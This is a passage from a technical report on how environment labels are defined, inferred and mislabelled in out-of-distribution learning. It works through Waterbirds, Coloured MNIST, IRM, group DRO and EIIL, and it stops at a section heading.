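# Must environment labels be accurate? Grouping rules, inferred environments and label errors in out-of-distribution learning

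## Environments, environment labels and the methods that use them

Out-of-distribution generalization is the area of machine learning concerned with prediction on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Ordinary training does little to prepare a model for such data, because it lowers average error on the training set, and any pattern that holds for most of that set helps to do so, even if it fails elsewhere. Many of the remedies proposed since the late 2010s start from training data divided into parts called environments, such as X-ray images from different hospitals, or texts from book reviews and from tweets. The training algorithm then favours patterns that hold in every environment. The division can contain mistakes, whether a person or an automated method made it. The effect of a mistake depends on how the training algorithm uses the division, so this report describes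 the algorithms first.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a rule that uses only the scenery is correct for 95% of the training images.

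The training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Sagawa and colleagues give only these two figures. The other three counts come from *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022), which uses the same training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

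Some papers attach these numbers to the wrong groups. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, which is inconsistent with the original paper's count of 56 waterbirds on land.

In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each background, so testing on them can show whether a model relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

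In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) repeats his hypothesis that models with no training errors can do so badly because they quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most training examples and memorize the minority that contradict it. Waterbirds has 240 such exceptions, few enough for a large network to memorize, but memorizing them does not help it classify new waterbirds on land. The network does still learn the bird's features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model on their own regenerated version of the data and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images. The same model reached 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so it had been giving the background too much weight. Ordinary training has no information about which of the two features will keep its relation to the class, and environment labels are one way to supply it.

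### What a useful environment variable must do

An environment, or domain, is a part of the data in which the relation between inputs and targets is fixed. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give each environment $e$ its own distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ over inputs and targets. Environments can be defined, for example, by location, time, measuring circumstances or experimental conditions. An environment label records which environment a training example belongs to. A group is a combination of class and environment, such as waterbirds on land. An invariant feature (here, the bird) has the same relation to the target in every environment, while a spurious feature (the scenery) has a relation to the target that changes between environments.

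Not every division of the data is of use. Write $Y$ for the target, $V$ for the invariant feature, $S$ for the spurious one and $E$ for the environment. A useful $E$ must satisfy

$$Y \perp E \mid V \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y \mid S, E=e) \neq P(Y \mid S, E=e') \ \text{ for some } e, e'.$$

The left-hand part requires that the environment give no further information about the target once the invariant feature is known. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives the example of hospitals, where the pathology determines the diagnosis and each hospital's imaging protocol affects the image in its own way. The paper also studies cases where the environment affects the target directly, as it would if two hospitals used different thresholds for the same diagnosis. The condition would then fail even if every image were labeled with the correct hospital.

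The right-hand part requires the spurious relation to vary between environments. For binary features, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) write this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* as $P(Y=S \mid e_1) \neq P(Y=S \mid e_2)$, meaning that the label agrees with the spurious feature more often in one environment than in the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe two ways a split into environments can fail. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so nothing varies between them. Splitting on an arbitrary variable does produce variation, but it can destroy the invariance the method is meant to find. In the extreme case, a split by class puts all waterbirds in one environment and all landbirds in the other, so the environment determines the target regardless of what the bird looks like.

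### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made Coloured MNIST from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It is more artificial than Waterbirds, which came from photographs, but every relevant probability is known exactly. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary class of 0, and digits 5 to 9 get a preliminary class of 1. A random flip then changes each image's class with probability 0.25, which gives the final label. Images with label 1 are coloured red and images with label 0 green, but a second random flip reverses the colour with a probability that depends on the environment. That probability is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 at test.

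The shape of the digit therefore predicts the class 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agreement, the share of examples whose colour matches the class label, is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training environments and 0.1 at test. Both parts of the condition hold because the relation between shape and class is constant and the relation between colour and class changes with $E$. Colour predicts the class better than shape in both training environments, but worse than chance at test.

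### Where the label enters each objective

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training on average loss. With $\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ for the loss of model $f$ on example $i$, it solves

$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not use environment labels. Arjovsky and colleagues found that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments of Coloured MNIST but 17.1% in the test environment.

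Methods that use environments replace this single average with one average per environment. Creager and colleagues write it in a form that makes the label visible:

$$R^e(f) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[e_i = e]\ \ell(f(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[e_i = e]}.$$

The environment label $e_i$ enters only through the indicator $\mathbb{1}[e_i=e]$, which is 1 when example $i$ has the label $e$ and 0 otherwise. Changing an example's label moves its loss from one environment's average to another's, without changing the image, the class or the loss itself.

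**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** splits the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and requires one classifier to be optimal in all environments at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Every constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes this impractical to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a version with a penalty, IRMv1:

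$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ changes as the predictions for that environment alone are rescaled. If it is zero in every environment, slightly rescaling the predictions in any one of them would not reduce its loss. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes nonzero gradients. Both terms depend on the environment labels through $R^e$.

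Suppose the two training environments in Coloured MNIST are the same size and the classes are balanced. Take a predictor that uses only colour and assigns probability 0.85, the best single value for the pooled data, to the class the colour suggests. It is too confident where colour agreement is 0.8 and not confident enough where it is 0.9, so the gradients in the two environments are about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of about 0.015. A predictor that uses only shape and assigns probability 0.75 has a penalty of zero, because that probability is correct in both environments. The colour predictor still has the lower average loss (a cross-entropy of 0.42 against 0.56), so the shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 19.

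Randomly assigning the same images to two environments makes colour agreement 0.85 in both, up to chance. Both gradients then vanish, and IRMv1 ranks the two predictors exactly as ERM does for any value of $\lambda$. IRMv1 can penalise the use of colour only because agreement differs between the original environments (0.8 and 0.9), and that difference depends entirely on how the environment labels divide the images.

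With the correct labels, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy at test, but its accuracy in the training environments fell to 70.8%. A perfect shape-based model would score 75% in both. Results on less artificial benchmarks have been mixed, and large comparisons in 2021 found no consistent advantage over ERM. A more recent experiment suggests that the environments partly explain these results. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three text datasets by three different mechanisms, made them vary in strength between two training environments, and reversed them at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters knew the shortcut and built the environments around it.

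**Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** does not look for a constant relation. It minimizes the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_f \ \max_g \ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad g_i = (y_i, e_i).$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues uses environment labels to assign examples to groups. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. Because small groups are easier to overfit, an adjusted version adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of group $g$, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. The labels therefore also affect the size of this adjustment, since they determine $n_g$.

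Group DRO needed more than correct labels to do well on the worst group. In the standard set-up, it scored 76.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it did no better than ERM (both scored 41.1%). Once a network fits every training example, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, so the labels have little effect on training. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. The group-size adjustment raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%.

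It also matters that $g_i$ includes the class. Minimizing the loss of the worst *environment* in Coloured MNIST would still favour colour over shape, because colour predicts the label better in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, minimizing the worst environment's loss leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. In Coloured MNIST, any weighted average of colour's accuracies, 0.8 and 0.9, is higher than shape's accuracy of 0.75.

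### Three further methods

CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between environments in the statistics of the learned features. *Deep CORAL* (2016) uses a loss proportional to the squared distance between the feature covariance matrices of two environments. Versions for several training environments commonly penalize differences in the feature means as well.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) adds a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict the environment from the features, with the environment labels as its targets. The main network is trained to predict the class while making the discriminator fail.

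Deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues' method, keeps the features of an ordinary ERM model and refits only its last layer on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. It requires environment labels only for that dataset.

### An accurate label that does not help

Waterbirds includes a background label for each image, which is the natural choice of environment label. The question is what each method can do with these labels if all 4,795 are correct.

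Grouping images by background helps IRM very little, at least in principle. The background determines the environment, so the relation between background and class cannot vary with $E$, and the right-hand part of the condition fails. Waterbirds appear in 1.6% of the images on land and 85% of those on water. A predictor that looks only at the background and outputs these two percentages is perfectly calibrated in each environment, so its IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero. A trained network may still behave differently under the penalty for other reasons, but nothing in the objective itself discourages the shortcut.

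Group DRO can use the same labels. Combining them with the class puts the 56 waterbirds on land in their own group. On that group, the background-only predictor gives the right class a probability of 1.6% and has an average loss above 4, so the group dominates training.

CORAL and domain-adversarial training may even perform worse because of them. When waterbirds make up 1.6% of one environment and 85% of the other, any feature that tracks the bird has a different distribution in each, so training to align the distributions discourages the use of that feature. Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong invariance whenever the invariant feature is distributed differently across environments.

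A different division would suit IRM. Creager and colleagues, who infer such divisions from a model's errors, prove that for binary features, a model relying on the spurious feature shows the greatest contrast between environments when one contains the examples where that feature agrees with the class and the other contains those where it disagrees. In Waterbirds, this puts 4,555 images in one environment and 240 in the other. With the environment names matched to the backgrounds as favourably as possible, the division agrees with the background annotation on 77% of the images, while labelling every image "land" would agree on 74%. The division is by far the better label for IRM, even though it is nearly worthless by the usual measure of label quality.

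Something similar happens with real metadata. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were text genres, and did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The genre labels were accurate, but the shortcut did not vary across genres.

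### What "wrong" can mean

Whether environment labels match the original annotation is therefore a separate question from whether they are useful for training. We can check the match by counting, treating the labels supplied with the dataset (the oracle labels) as correct. To find out whether the labels are useful, we have to train a model and test it, preferably on its worst group, and the answer can differ from one method to the next.

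Errors in *class* labels are a separate problem, and *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) belongs to a line of work on it. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse because a quarter of the class labels in Coloured MNIST contradict the digit by design, while all of its environment labels are correct. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) isolate errors in environment labels by leaving the class labels unchanged and training on oracle environment labels, randomly corrupted ones and ones written by vision-language models.

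Errors in environment labels also differ in kind. **Random errors** occur regardless of what an example looks like, and they make the environments more alike. Even when few labels are wrong overall, a large share of a small group can be mislabelled. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds flip at random, about 53 waterbirds on water are moved into the group "waterbirds on land". That group keeps about 53 of its own members, so about half of it is wrong even though 95% of the background labels are correct.

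Systematic errors depend on some property of the example. Sagawa and colleagues tested a case on CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick, which puts every woman without lipstick in the wrong group, and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM, so a related attribute can preserve most of the benefit. Because the experiment changed both the attribute and the number of groups, it is unclear how much of the eight-point loss came from using lipstick as the label.

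An **over-coarse grouping** uses one label for examples in which the spurious feature relates to the class in different ways, even if no label is false. Merging the two training environments of Coloured MNIST leaves IRM with nothing to compare. If Waterbirds is grouped by class alone, a model that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land can still score 95% on waterbirds as a whole, so group DRO would not raise the weight of those 56.

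Labels can also be **missing**, for some or all examples, in which case an algorithm must infer them or do without. A method that trains without environment labels may still use them at later stages. *ProME* (2026), for example, uses no group labels to build its environments and train its representation, but it uses group-annotated validation data to refit the classifier, tune it and select the final model. Kirichenko and colleagues observed in 2022 that the group-robustness methods they reviewed, including those that infer groups, all tuned their settings on validation sets with many minority examples.

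## Labels from metadata, fixed rules and clustering

Most datasets record the source, date or conditions of each example, and the easiest way to get environment labels is to copy one of these entries. Practitioners also combine several entries with a fixed rule or, when there is no suitable record, cluster the inputs. In each case they assume that the shortcut's relation to the target differs between the resulting environments, but studies seldom test this assumption.

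### Sources and sites

DomainBed, a 2020 platform by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for comparing out-of-distribution methods, uses the sources of its images as environments. In PACS, one of its datasets, the environments are photographs, artistic images, cartoons and sketches. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of real-world datasets, includes Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images and each hospital is an environment. In its collection of wildlife photographs, each camera is an environment.

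Metadata labels such as the hospital are rarely wrong, because the origin of a file is seldom in doubt. Whether they help depends on whether the shortcut predicts disease differently across sites. If every hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the type of scanner predicts disease about equally well at every site, so comparing sites does not lead IRM to discard it. A hospital label can also be too coarse, for instance when one hospital has two scanners whose images relate to the diagnosis in different ways.

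*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared eight algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group DRO and CORAL, on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. On the X-rays, no method consistently beat ERM by a significant margin. The paper also cites the WILDS results for Camelyon17, where IRM and Deep CORAL scored more than ten percentage points below ERM.

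Weak results like these could come from the training methods or from the environments, and further experiments by Zhang and colleagues help to separate the two. In one, they kept the environments and added a shortcut to the data, a copy of the target flipped with a different probability in each environment. In the strongest version, the copy was correct for 100%, 90% and 80% of the examples in the three training environments, and for 10% at test. Across this and other shifts they added, some methods did marginally better than ERM on the intensive-care records, but only where the spurious correlation was strong. Accurate site labels thus became somewhat more useful once the sites differed in a known shortcut, but the small gains suggest that the environments were not the only problem.

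Researchers can also use whole datasets as environments. In *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) did this with two datasets for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Accuracy rose from 63.32% with ordinary pooling to 63.80%, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.17. The test questions came from one of the two training sources, so this small gain is weak evidence about shortcuts that fail on new data.

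### Fixed rules on metadata

A rule can combine several entries in the record. In *CARE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict from a short stretch of movement whether a pedestrian or cyclist will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. They sort precipitation into three levels and the day into four six-hour periods, which gives up to twelve environments. They assume that weather and time of day change the misleading patterns in the data but not the relation between movement and intention. They do not name a particular feature that behaves this way.

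The precipitation levels are about equal in size because the rule sets their boundaries at quantiles of the training data. Crossing them with the time of day produces environments of unequal size. Of the 28,272 training examples, 4,396 fall in the largest environment and 97 in the smallest. Some environments that occur in training are absent from the test set.

Small environments cause trouble because CARE computes an IRM-style penalty for each environment within each training batch, and a batch has 16 examples. With random batches, even the largest environment supplies only two or three examples at a time. The smallest appears in about one batch in 19, nearly always as a single example. Write $g_e$ for the true gradient in environment $e$, $\hat g_e$ for its estimate from $n_e$ examples, and $\Sigma_e$ for the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Then

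$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_e\|^2 = \|g_e\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_e)}{n_e}.$$

The penalty should measure only the first term. When $n_e$ is 1 or 2, the second term can easily be larger, so the penalty mostly reflects how much individual examples vary.

Using the environments did not improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues held out one large environment, froze the pretrained network and trained a linear classifier on its features. Accuracy on the held-out environment was 76.5% both with and without the penalty. When the network also learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the input, the penalty lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 77.4%.

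These figures come from one random seed and one held-out environment, and the study did not compare its grouping rule with another rule or a random grouping. In addition, the penalty acts on a contrastive loss, which trains the network to match two versions of the same movement, rather than on the prediction of intentions. The flat result is therefore only weak evidence against using weather and time of day as environments.

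A rule can instead target a known shortcut. Adult-Confounded is a version of a census-income dataset in which race and sex are the spurious features. For the oracle environments, *Environment Diversification* crosses both with the class, as *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) sets out:

| Environment | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-black men | Black women |
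| 2 | Non-black women | Black men |
| 3 | Black men | Non-black women |
| 4 | Black women | Non-black men |

Within each environment, race and sex both predict the class perfectly, but the direction of the relationship changes between environments. Men belong to class 1 in environments 1 and 3 and to class 0 in environments 2 and 4, so comparing environments exposes the shortcut. Dividing the same people by race and sex alone would use the same accurate metadata but would not expose it, because each environment would contain only one combination of race and sex. Grouping Waterbirds by background has the same problem.

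Grunenwald and colleagues used gender in a similar way on a collection of biographies, where the task was to distinguish two professions, one typically male and one typically female. They resampled the data so that a person's gender matched the profession's typical gender in 99% of the examples in one environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the relation at test. Test accuracy averaged 78.8% for IRM and 43.4% for ERM over ten pairs of professions. The gain is large and the correlation occurs naturally, but the experimenters again knew the shortcut in advance.

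### Collection batches

Data collected over a long period often come in batches, and the batch number is another ready-made label. The Gas Sensor dataset contains about 13,000 measurements from 16 chemical sensors over 36 months, in ten chronological batches. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the batches as environments and uses the first five for training and the last five for testing. Its method penalizes the variance of the average loss $R^e$ across environments.

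The readings change as the sensors age, so a model that works in every batch should rely less on properties that drift. But the batches average 3.6 months each, and a sensor can also drift within that time, in which case a single batch label covers different conditions.

The mix of gases may also change from one batch to the next. The same reading can then indicate one gas in an early batch and another in a later one, only because the second gas has become more common. Unless the stable part of the readings identifies the gas with certainty, $P(Y \mid V)$ then differs between batches, and the environment gives extra information about the target. Grunenwald and colleagues make the same qualification for IRM, which they say needs stable class proportions across environments when the target produces the inputs, as a gas produces sensor readings.

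### Clusters of the inputs

MetroPT-3 contains sensor readings from a metro train's air compressor, which switches between operating modes that the dataset does not label. Cao and colleagues therefore construct environments from the inputs. They apply principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation, and keep five dimensions. K-means clustering then divides the examples into three environments by assigning each to the nearest of three centres. The dataset has only about five features, so PCA does little more than rotate them, and rotation does not change the distances that K-means uses.

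This procedure assumes that the clusters correspond to modes of operation and that the misleading relations differ between those modes. Clustering does not guarantee either assumption. The clusters might instead separate high target values from low ones, or follow whichever sensor has the widest range.

There is also a limit on what clustering can contribute. A hospital's name can distinguish two patients whose X-rays look the same. A cluster label cannot, because it is a function of the input, $E = g(X)$, and so

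$$P(Y \mid X, E) = P(Y \mid X).$$

Teney and colleagues argue more generally that the joint distribution of inputs and targets cannot reveal which correlations are spurious, so any improvement must come from the information used to create the environments. With clustering, that information is the choice of what to cluster. Someone who clusters only the background of an image assumes that the background is misleading, whereas someone who clusters all five features of MetroPT-3 makes no assumption about which feature is misleading.

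The number of clusters also matters. Cao and colleagues set a minimum size and merge any smaller cluster with its nearest neighbour. This avoids environments as small as the smallest in CARE, but it may combine examples whose shortcuts work differently. Choosing a small number of clusters can also combine such examples. C-MAPSS, their dataset of simulated jet engines, has six recorded operating conditions, but one of their experiments clusters the operating settings into three environments, so some conditions must share an environment.

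### Predicting the environment from the inputs

Cao and colleagues use mutual information to check the environments they construct. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and is measured here in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

The check estimates three quantities on the training data. The first is how well the inputs predict the environment, $I(E;X)$, measured for the single most informative feature and as a sum over the top features. The second is how much information the environment gives about the target, $I(E;Y)$. The third is a residual, $I(E;Y) - I(E;\hat Y)$, where $\hat Y$ is an ERM model's prediction from the inputs alone. Cao and colleagues interpret a residual near zero as a sign that the inputs account for the association between environment and target.

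| Dataset | Environments | $I(E;X)$, best feature | $I(E;X)$, summed | $I(E;Y)$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scania trucks | 3 clusters of a classifier's errors | 0.396 | 4.757 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| C-MAPSS | Operating condition | 0.501 | 0.954 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Gas Sensor | Batch | 0.591 | 7.790 | 0.132 | −0.003 |
| MetroPT-3 | 3 clusters of inputs | 0.626 | 1.146 | 0.469 | −0.161 |

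All four constructions pass the threshold of 0.05 nats that Cao and colleagues set for the best feature. The summed figures are harder to interpret because ten batches allow at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats of information about the batch, so a sum of 7.79 must include the same information several times.

MetroPT-3 has the highest score in the best-feature column, as expected for environments made from the features. Its clusters are also informative about the target. A label with three values carries at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats, so at least 43% of the information in the cluster label is about the target. This is a step towards the split by class that Arjovsky and colleagues warned against. The large negative residual means that the model's predictions are even more closely related to the clusters than the true targets are.

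The near-zero residuals offer limited reassurance because $X$ contains the spurious features as well as the invariant ones, so an association through $X$ may depend on a shortcut. A model that fits its training data perfectly also has $\hat Y = Y$ on that data, so the residual is exactly zero however the environments are defined. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds would pass the residual check for this reason, despite its poor worst-group accuracy.

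Predictability itself is a poor guide to usefulness. Cao and colleagues argue that an invariance penalty has nothing to act on unless the inputs predict the environment. The two parts of the condition for a useful environment, written as mutual information, give a different requirement:

$$I(E;Y \mid V) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(E;Y \mid S) > 0.$$

No quantity in the check separates the invariant feature $V$ from the spurious feature $S$. The gap between predictability and usefulness is easy to calculate for Coloured MNIST, with balanced classes and equal environments, and for Waterbirds grouped by background, if every image reveals its background:

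| Environment labels | $I(E;X)$ | $I(E;Y \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, original | 0.0014 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds, by background | 0.57 | 0 |

An image in Coloured MNIST carries almost no information about its environment, because the two environments have the same proportions of red and green images and of each digit. The $I(E;X)$ of these environment labels would be about 35 times below the 0.05 threshold, yet IRM used them to learn to ignore colour. The background labels in Waterbirds would pass easily but give IRM nothing to compare. The check can flag a random partition, which has an $I(E;X)$ of about zero, but it would also flag Coloured MNIST.

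Cao and colleagues also varied the weight of their invariance penalty. On C-MAPSS, the prediction error fell from 111.48 without the penalty to 107.60 at the best weight, with a standard deviation of 0.96 over five seeds at that weight. On MetroPT-3, the error was 0.583 without the penalty and between 0.476 and 0.578 with it, and the standard deviation over seeds was 0.029 at one of the weights. The penalty probably reduces error on C-MAPSS, but Cao and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with random environments or any other grouping, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on how the examples were divided.

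### Different groupings of the same data

Teney and colleagues did run that comparison, using VQA-CP, a visual question answering dataset designed so that the type of question predicts different answers in training and at test. For example, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set.

Their method trains a shared feature extractor $f_\theta$ with a separate linear classifier $W_e$ for each environment, and penalizes differences between the classifiers:

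$$\min_{\theta,\, W_1, \dots, W_m} \ \sum_{e=1}^{m} \ \sum_{i:\, e_i = e} \ell\big(W_e f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_e(W_e).$$

At test time, the model uses the average of the classifiers. A feature that is equally predictive everywhere can have the same weight in every classifier, while a feature whose relation to the answer varies makes the weights diverge.

They compared three ways of creating the environments. One assigned questions at random. Another used the dataset's 65 question types, distributed over a smaller number of equal-sized environments. The third replaced the question types with K-means clusters of the questions, based on the words each one contains. The table gives accuracy on questions whose answers are neither yes or no nor a number:

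| Environments | Validation (as in training) | Test (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 54.74% | 43.33% |
| Random | 53.34% | 43.51% |
| Clusters of questions | 54.10% | 46.35% |
| Question types | 53.87% | 47.60% |

The model trained with a random partition has the same architecture and penalty as the models in the two rows below it, but it gains almost nothing over ordinary training. Their improvement must therefore come from how they divide the questions. Clustering achieved about 70% of the gain from grouping by question type, without using the question-type annotations.

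Clusterings that agreed more closely with the question types also led to higher accuracy. Teney and colleagues measured agreement with the Rand index, the share of pairs of examples that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Matching the question types helped here because the question type was itself the source of the shortcut.

Clustering by answers, by image features, or by combinations of these with the question words failed on both ordinary and shifted test data. The version that worked relied on knowing that a model should not depend too heavily on the general form of a question. Teney and colleagues concede that using question types somewhat defeats the purpose of VQA-CP, since its makers built the shift around them. The experiment shows how much a good grouping can help, but not how to find one when the shift is unknown.

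Accuracy peaked at 15 environments and then declined, probably because each environment had too little varied data. Assigning question types to environments at random also worked better than assigning them to maximize or minimize differences in the distribution of answers. Randomly assigning whole types keeps the answers fairly similar across environments while still separating the shortcuts, whereas randomly assigning individual questions removes the differences in both answers and shortcuts.

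Teney and colleagues also ran an experiment on the GQA dataset, using several wordings of some training questions. With 6,000 training examples, adding the alternative wordings to the pooled data lowered accuracy from 28.42% to 27.69%. Placing one wording of each question in each of four environments raised it to 32.91%, so the extra wordings helped only when they were separated into environments. With 188,000 examples, the gain shrank to about one percentage point. A different division of GQA, with a balanced sample in one environment and an unbalanced sample in the other, reduced accuracy.

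Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average strength of a planted shortcut constant and varied only the gap in its strength between two training environments. If the shortcut agrees with the class 85% of the time on average, a gap of 20 points means 75% agreement in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM behaves like ERM, as it does with a random partition. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. This suggests that a grouping can be useful even if it separates the shortcut's behaviour imperfectly.

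A well-chosen grouping does not guarantee a large gain. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, planted a token in a natural language inference dataset. The token matched the class in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. When the token was always misleading at test, IRM scored 83.5%, ERM 79.2% and a model trained without the token 88.9%. IRM therefore recovered less than half of what ERM lost to the token, although the experimenters had built the environments around that exact shortcut. In their further experiments, ERM did better than IRM when the shortcut was weak or appeared in few examples, or when the training set was small.

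## Inferring environments from a biased model: EIIL

A cluster label depends only on the input, but showing whether a shortcut pointed to the right class takes a label that also depends on the class. In Coloured MNIST, anyone who knows to check colour can compare an image's colour with its class and tell whether they agree. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues released in 2020 and published in 2021, replaces this knowledge of which feature to check with the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model. If that model relies on the shortcut, its errors will mostly be examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

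### The algorithm

EIIL first infers two environments and then trains a new model on them:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on all the data, normally with ERM.
2. Freeze the reference model and give every training example $i$ a random probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$.
3. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the frozen model as large as possible.
4. Draw each example's environment from its final probabilities.
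5. Discard the reference model and train another from scratch, using IRM or group DRO with the inferred labels.

Step 3 reverses the usual roles in IRM, where the environments are fixed and the model changes to reduce the penalty. To make the search possible, Creager and colleagues replace the indicator $\mathbb{1}[e_i=e]$ in the environment loss with the probability $q_i(e)$:

$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_{e} \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi, q)\big\|.$$

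With two environments, the search optimizes one number per training example. It took 10,000 steps on Coloured MNIST and 20,000 on Waterbirds, where it added 0.4% to the total training time.

For a binary classifier with a single output, we can work out where the search should end. Write the class as $y_i = \pm 1$ and the reference model's output as $s_i$, positive when it predicts class $+1$. With cross-entropy loss, example $i$ contributes

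$$g_i = -\frac{y_i s_i}{1+e^{y_i s_i}}$$

to the gradient. This is negative when the model's prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when all the negative ones are in one environment and all the positive ones in the other. The best possible $q$ therefore separates the reference model's correct predictions from its errors.

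This result depends on dividing by $N$, the size of the whole dataset. If the search used the ordinary environment loss $R^e$, which divides by the size of the environment, it could raise the penalty by isolating a few of the worst errors.

### The binning shortcut

Creager and colleagues also give a faster method that needs no gradient search. It sorts the training examples into bins by the reference model's output, so examples in the same bin have nearly the same output. Within each bin, it puts examples of one class in the first environment and examples of the other class in the second. The same output then corresponds to different classes in the two environments, which is the greatest possible violation of invariance.

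The violation in each bin is equally large whichever class goes into the first environment, so the method has many equally good solutions. Suppose a reference model for Coloured MNIST uses only colour, which gives one bin of red images and one of green. If the first environment contains the class that the colour suggests from each bin, the division separates the model's correct predictions from its errors. If it contains class 1 from both bins, the data are split by class, the extreme case of a useless division that Arjovsky and colleagues described.

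Creager and colleagues found that the shortcut separated errors from correct predictions on Coloured MNIST, where the reference model was so confident that its predictions filled only two bins. On CivilComments, a set of about 269,000 online comments to be classified as toxic or not, they skipped the bins and split the data directly by the reference model's errors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes EIIL in the same way and presents it alongside Just Train Twice, a 2021 method whose second round of training concentrates on the first model's errors.

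### A better split that matches 55% of the labels

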